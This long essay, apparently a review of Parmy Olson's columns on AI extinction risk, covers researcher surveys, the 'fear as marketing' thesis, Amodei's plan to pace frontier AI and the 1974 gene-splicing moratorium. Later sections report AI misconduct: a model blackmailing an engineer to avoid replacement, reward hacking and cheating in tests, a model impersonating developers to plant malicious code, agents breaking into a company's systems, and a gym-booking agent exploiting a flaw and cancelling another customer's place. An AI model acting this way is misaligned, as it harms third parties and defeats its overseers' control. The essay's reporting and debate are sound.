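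People who already fear AI may be more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by sending an invitation that mentioned only the future of AI progress, and by paying people to take part. In 2023, researchers who said they had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%.

"Disempowerment" also covers futures in which nobody dies, and AI Impacts says there is some evidence that respondents had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind. People are also bad at estimating small probabilities. Researchers in a separate project gave respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that this is a single surprising result, and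 that nobody knows whether the lower numbers are better.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), however, reports a University College London survey that 4,260 researchers answered in the summer of 2024. When asked an open question about what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first, with 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

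The two teams have criticised each other's methods, but their results don't strictly conflict. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance when asked for a number and still think first of fake news when asked about worries in general. Alexander's statement that outside experts are "just as concerned" as company leaders is therefore true for the first kind of question and doubtful for the second. Amodei and Altman put extinction near the top of the list of dangers, but most of the field in 2024 did not. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

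O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. This counts against the view that the industry as a whole wants people to be afraid.

These surveys are good evidence that the fear did not start as a sales pitch, but much weaker evidence that it is correct, because no respondent has a tested method for calculating the risk. Individual estimates are so far apart that most must be badly wrong. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one. LeCun runs an AI company too, so a financial interest does not reliably push people towards alarm.

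### Whether fear sells

People suspected AI companies of advertising through fear well before 2023. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full version for fear of misuse and gave a few news outlets a demonstration. Some critics called this a publicity stunt, as Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. The technology journalist Brian Merchant applied the idea to ChatGPT in the Los Angeles Times in March 2023, a few months before Olson's column, and has kept making the argument in his newsletter. He was more specific than Olson, arguing that the apocalyptic talk was really aimed at corporate customers, who would pay for a share of such power or for protection from it.

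This is plausible, but neither writer offers evidence from customers. Such evidence could include a survey of the managers who buy AI tools, or sales figures from before and after a prominent warning. Sales of AI soared after May 2023, but they were already soaring before then, and people could try the products for themselves.

A company that calls its own product a possible cause of extinction also invites lawsuits, strict laws and public hatred, which is the main point of Alexander's remark about a dumb plot. In April 2026, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman asked the public to lower the temperature, and the columnist asked who had raised it. These risks were less obvious in 2023, though, so they are a better argument against giving such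 warnings now than against the claim that the warnings once helped the companies.

Neither side in this exchange says much about one benefit of the warnings, recruitment. A scientist who thinks AI could be catastrophic may prefer to work at a lab whose leaders say the same. Olson came close to making this point in her 2026 column on Anthropic's "cult of safety". A warning would help a company recruit only if its staff thought the leaders meant it, so here sincerity is also in the company's interest.

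### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction thesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and the later studies also asked how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

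The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it and raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce worry about present harms, and in the first study they slightly increased it. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

One result did support Olson's argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of comparisons. The third, larger study found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi report in their results that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more careful claim than their title.

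The experiments are evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They don't test Olson's main concern, which is what regulators, editors and funders do. An editor with limited space may have to choose between a story about extinction and one about bias, even if readers can worry about both. The control group saw no headlines, so comparing it with the extinction group can't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about bias.

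Extinction did gain political attention. *Nature* complained about this in a June 2023 editorial, and *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that answers the editorial, notes that the subject had by then reached the White House and Downing Street. Britain's summit on AI safety that November is a real example of what Olson feared. More than a hundred civil society groups and experts signed an open letter saying that the summit had shut out the people AI was already affecting.

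But both measures she was worried about went ahead. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI in July 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement. The final AI Act obliges companies to publish a summary of the material they use to train general-purpose models, so if the warnings were meant to stop the transparency rule, they failed. The Act also has further rules for models that pose what it calls systemic risk.

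OpenAI did lobby to weaken the Act, but its lobbying does not fit the distraction thesis well. Time magazine obtained a paper that the company had sent to European officials in September 2022, eight months before the extinction statement. In it, OpenAI objected to proposals that could have put systems like GPT-3 into the law's high-risk category, which carried much heavier duties. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote. Parliament's later version of the Act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. So in the lobbying we have documents for, OpenAI argued that its product was fairly harmless.

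Altman's behaviour in May 2023 is better evidence for Olson. That month he told the US Senate that the most powerful models should need a government licence, and he signed the extinction statement. Between the two, he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon took this back. He asked for rules on future systems while resisting rules on those he was already selling. This shows which kind of regulation he preferred, but not that he gave the warning to get it.

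### From warning to reassurance

Olson was still making the distraction argument in September 2024, when, according to NDTV's summary of her column, she wrote that science-fiction scenarios "have distracted us" from AI's more insidious harms. In a January 2025 column, which NDTV ran as *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025), she argued instead that Altman's "promises of a bright future" drew attention away from jobs, education, bias and security.

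The column critiques public statements Altman made over a few days. In one interview, he admitted that his earlier date for AGI, 2025, was "totally random" and predicted that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's new term. Olson thinks the admission made the new prediction sound more credible. She also contrasts a blog post in which he stressed the importance of safety with an interview a month earlier, in which he said that after AGI the world would go on "mostly the same way". She thought that claim would appeal to politicians who already wanted light regulation, including Trump, to whose inauguration Altman was giving $1 million.

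If frightening talk served OpenAI in 2023 and soothing talk served it in 2025, the theory risks explaining anything Altman might say. The narrower claim that he answers questions about the present by talking about the future holds up better. Olson has a good example. When Bloomberg asked him about the energy AI consumes, he replied that nuclear fusion was "gonna work", and soon.

She was also right about OpenAI's direction. Two years after proposing licences himself, Altman told senators in May 2025 that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI.

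Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, saw a similar change in how the company described its past. In March 2025 it published a post on safety that presented the slow release of GPT-2 as a product of outdated thinking. OpenAI said its staff had expected AGI to arrive in one sudden leap, and so had treated the systems of the day with "outsized caution". Brundage, who had helped plan the release, said none of the caution rested on that idea. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned, which was the approach it now claimed to favour. He thought the new account set up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and the company could keep shipping products unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's request for comment.

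Brundage was defending his own work, but his account makes it less likely that the caution of 2019 was a stunt. The company's post also weakens the marketing thesis, because a business that profits from alarm has little reason to disown its most famous warning. Perhaps the market had changed, since by 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT and OpenAI no longer had to convince anyone that its models were powerful.

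## Olson's columns of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Olson still treated extinction as a side issue. In a column that the Taipei Times printed that month, she complained that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were racing towards AGI without a clear idea of what it was. Altman had called AGI a "weakly defined term", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed the effort as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The column mentions existential risk once, in half a sentence, as a worry of computer scientists and Elon Musk.

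Her own worry was that a vague goal leads to unintended consequences. She wanted targets that anyone could check, such as cutting errors in medical diagnosis by 30% or raising students' proficiency in maths by 15%. She closed by warning tech leaders against "trying to build gods" and ending up like J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and, she writes, regretted it. The comparison doesn't fit her complaint very well, because the bomb was an unusually well-defined goal and the trouble came from achieving it.

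Two months later, Olson was alarmed that governments were losing interest in AI safety. The Star, in Malaysia, reprinted her column on the subject as *AI sometimes deceives to survive. Does anybody care?* (2025). The Trump administration had scrapped an executive order that pushed companies to test their models for safety, and had hollowed out the body that did the testing. Olson wrote that this would be less worrying if researchers were not seeing AI behave in ways they called self-preserving and deceptive. A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Opus 4, in a fictional office scenario, often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. In 2023 Olson had feared that talk of dangerous AI would distract regulators, but now she was complaining that they ignored it.

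In the first half of 2026, Olson was the guest on *Here's Why Some AI Might Be Too Dangerous To Release*, a Bloomberg podcast episode about Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its model Mythos. The fear was that hackers would use Mythos, a more familiar danger than a model acting against its makers' wishes.

By August 2026 Olson attributed models' deception to reinforcement learning, the "original sin" in her headline. In this training method, a model gets a numerical score for each answer, perhaps +1.5 for a good one and -2.0 for a bad one, and changes to score higher. A shortcut that fools the scorer gets the same score as honest work. Researchers call taking such shortcuts reward hacking.

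Her best evidence comes from testers outside the companies. The British government's AI Security Institute gave a cybersecurity challenge to an Anthropic model running without its guardrails against hacking. When ordinary methods failed, the model looked up the people who maintained an open-source project, posed as software developers to win their trust and tried to insert malicious code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that telling an OpenAI model from 2025 not to cheat made no difference to how often it cheated. The model broke the rules in 14 of 20 attempts at one task even after METR told it the work would help Alzheimer's research.

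These results support her claim that models deceive, but she goes further by quoting Connor Leahy, who runs the US arm of ControlAI, a group campaigning against superintelligence. He says engineers cannot solve the problem with mathematics and that a whole civilisation would need generations to make progress. He may be right, but tests that catch models cheating can't show that nobody will learn to train them better, especially when one of the tested models had lost its guardrails and another was a year old.

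Olson also reports that people close to Amodei say he sincerely wants to build AI safely. She thinks commercial pressure will stop him anyway. *Supremacy* makes the same argument about two other founders.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September 2026 and wrote on X that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post received more than 100 million views, although Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Coxon most feared recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) explained that he and other insiders thought models would soon be able to improve themselves and would then become much harder to predict or control, but that they were not describing an imminent threat.

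A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon offered no emails or specific incidents as evidence, and proposed neither a law nor a different way of doing the research. That is a fair complaint about a whistleblower, but it matters less here because his chief executive agreed with him in television interviews that Sunday. Both men thought something terrifying could happen within months, according to Ma (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*.

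The day before those interviews, Amodei had published his own answer, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet.

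He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying that period's weak models to learn how to control strong ones would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers now have something to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

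His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

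He says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He prefers coordination because it would gain time without the labs losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. Anthropic had made a similar argument earlier in the year, writing that if one lab paused alone, it would only "change who the front-runner is". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes that passage at second hand.

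Coordination also faces legal and political obstacles. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had already warned that it might rule out a joint pause. Altman and Musk endorsed the essay within hours, but two days later President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*. The White House later accepted part of the plan, and by late November Amodei could cite an accord in which it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

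### Olson's case for stopping

Olson published *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* on 14 September. She argues that if Amodei truly agreed with Coxon, he would halt his company's most advanced research, particularly any work on agents that can create their own successors. Some researchers say they can do this work safely in a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from the internet. Olson replies that models have escaped before. She adds that, for competitive reasons, Anthropic and OpenAI have hidden details of how their models process information, which makes the models harder to monitor.

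She regards outside auditors as a way of putting off the decision. Karpf (2026) explains in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* how they could fail. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because governments force them to. An evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and earns a fifth as much as the person at the next desk will sooner or later apply for a job there. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

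Agreeing with Coxon commits Amodei to stopping only if stopping would make people safer, or if taking part is wrong regardless. Amodei denies that stopping would make people safer, because other labs would carry on. Olson describes his view as a common belief in Silicon Valley that superintelligence is inevitable and so the "good guys" must get there first. That belief is convenient for every lab, but Olson still needs to explain what would happen after Anthropic stopped, and her comparison with other dangerous research is only a partial explanation.

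At the end of November, Amodei returned to the question in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This is where he and Olson really differ, since she thinks the dangers of trying to build superintelligence "may simply be too great". A week later he was less absolute, saying he would support a pause if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

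His answer also misses part of her demand, because she asked him to stop one line of research and he defended AI development as a whole. He has conceded a little on that research. He now wants a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each record-setting model before using it for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this extremely feeble. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50, and he now thinks 85 would be more accurate. If, as he supposes for the sake of argument, six more generations of models separate the take-off from a dangerous level of capability, the waits add up to twelve weeks.

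Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has a more complete version of Olson's position. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing. Lifland thinks the slowdown needs to last many years, far longer than the American lead, so a purely domestic plan wouldn't provide enough time. The proposal addresses Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, which Olson mostly treats as an excuse.

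### The 1974 moratorium

Olson cites the voluntary pause on certain gene-splicing experiments as a precedent for stopping. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment, and laboratories seem to have complied. One kind of experiment gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour-causing ones, to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria.

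The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with safety rules. Riskier experiments needed stricter containment, and a few remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

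So scientists can stop dangerous work quickly, across borders and without a treaty, which is more than Amodei's essay might suggest. But they stopped together, for a short time, while they worked out how to continue, which is closer to Amodei's plan than to a halt by one company. Berg's earlier decision to stop on his own is a better example for Olson. He had planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut, but he shelved the experiment in 1971 after another scientist objected, with no assurance that anyone else would hold back.

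Berg gave up an experiment, though, while Amodei would be giving up his company's place in a race worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Money had only begun to matter in gene splicing at the time of Berg's pause. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech, which made its name using the method, opened in 1976.

The biologists could also say exactly which experiments they meant, but recursive self-improvement has no clear boundary, since engineers already use AI to write the code that trains the next AI. Someone who asks Claude to fix a bug in Claude's training software is doing a little of what Olson wants to stop. A workable ban would need a limit on how much of the process may run without people, and nobody has agreed on one.

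Her other example, the United Arab Emirates' promise not to enrich uranium, supports her argument less because the country made that promise in exchange for access to American nuclear technology, under a 2009 agreement.

### Whether Anthropic could live on its existing models

Olson expects investors to object, but she argues that Anthropic could stay "extremely valuable" by helping customers use the models it already has. It would become an IT provider, which she admits is more boring than racing to superintelligence. Many companies would rather have small, cheap models for specific tasks, she writes, and OpenAI cut the price of its small Luna model by 80% in July as customers watched their spending. Newport similarly argues that giving up the riskiest agents need not involve much financial sacrifice.

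The Luna example can also count against her argument. If the price of a small model can fall by four-fifths in one cut, a company that sells only existing models must find many more customers or charge for something else, such as installation and support. Its rivals would also keep improving.

Anthropic's finances partly support both sides. Its securities filing of 2 November 2026, as Fortune reported that month, shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. A business that size could surely survive a halt to one kind of research. But the same filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic could use some of that computing power to serve existing customers, but it needs very fast growth to pay for all of it. Olson is probably right that a more cautious Anthropic could be a good business,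 though it would be worth much less than the roughly $1 trillion valuation she reported in June.

### Jobs and the demand for agents

In the same months, Olson was also arguing that the companies exaggerate. In *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about* (June 2026), she accused Amodei and Altman of changing their stories about employment to suit their audience. They had predicted mass job losses while selling to businesses that wanted to cut labour costs. Now both were preparing to sell shares to the public and sounded reassuring. Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which grows to fill their time.

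Altman's reversal fits her account, but Amodei's is much less clear. Olson writes that he had warned AI "would" eliminate more than half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but Cohen (2026), in *Don't go quietly into the AI night*, reports that he said it "could" eliminate "half". Amodei had already made the 90% argument, in almost the same words, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, seven months before the jobs warning and long before the share sale. He expected the comforting effect first and the painful one later, as AI took over the remaining 10%. Her theory also does not easily explain why he published an essay about losing control of AI in September 2026, with the share sale still ahead.

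Her more original prediction in that column is that the jobs that survive will undergo a "quiet degradation" that employment statistics will miss. She draws on a book by the Financial Times journalist Sarah O'Connor to describe subtitle translators who now correct a machine's drafts and warehouse workers who stand still while robots bring them products.

In November she turned to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for their users. Demand was weak, according to Olson (2026), in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*. During the week of Halloween, Uber and Uber Eats handled 320 million trips, and agents booked 504 of them, or about one in 635,000. The research firm Gartner found that fewer than 10% of agent deployments by businesses were producing a "robust" return. Commonwealth Bank in Australia had reversed plans to cut 45 customer-service jobs after agents led to a surge in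 calls. (That was in August 2025, and the system was a voice bot, so it says little about the agents of late 2026.)

The Uber figure partly reflects which services agents can access. Battelle (2026), in *The AI Debate*, notes that United Airlines and Amazon have banned agents from buying on their sites, which he attributes to a fight over "who owns the customer". Olson reports that Muse, Meta's consumer agent, can't use services from Apple, Amazon or several large banks. Muse still reached 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks, and more than a quarter of them used it daily.

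Olson writes that the use of agents would have to rise by 2,000% to 3,000%, to between 21 and 31 times its present level, to justify the trillions of dollars going into data centres. She doesn't say where the estimate comes from. Anthropic's revenue, much of it from business customers and coding tools, offers a rough comparison. It grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. If the use of agents grew by 47% every quarter, it would reach her range in two years or a little more, and she gives the industry two or three years. But Anthropic's growth is slowing, revenue is an imperfect measure of use, and the company made an operating loss in the third quarter. OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly changed in October and November, at about $50 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal.

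Olson gave a better summary in her August column than in the November one, writing that agents were still largely confined to software developers and tech enthusiasts. They have become a very large business among developers, but almost nobody uses one to order dinner.

### Dangerous and unwanted

An AI system can be too dangerous to build and still find few customers, because the danger depends on what the most capable systems can do in the wrong conditions, while demand depends on whether ordinary ones are reliable and easy to use. Sometimes the same fault causes both problems. In August Olson wrote about Andrew Bird, an Australian technologist who asked an AI agent to get him into a popular gym class. The agent exploited a flaw in the gym's booking system and later cancelled another customer's place on the waiting list. Few people would want such an assistant, and a more powerful one could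 do serious damage.

Weak demand even helps her case for stopping, since people lose less by giving up something they hardly want. Weak demand is harder to reconcile with her commercial advice. In September she wrote that existing technology could still unlock hundreds of billions of dollars, and in November that many agents were doing work that cheaper, traditional software could do. She can hold both views if the money comes from narrow uses such as matching invoices with purchase orders. But that would take a great many such uses, and she names only a few.

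Her change of mind since 2023 is harder to follow, because she doesn't revisit her earlier argument in her columns of June, August or November 2026. The reasons she gives in September are that AI systems have deceived their overseers, manipulated people and exploited security flaws to reach a goal. These are respectable reasons to change her mind, and most of them did not exist when she called the fear of extinction absurd. But they don't explain what she now thinks of the people who were already afraid in 2023, some of whom, as Alexander pointed out, were giving the same warnings before they had anything to sell.
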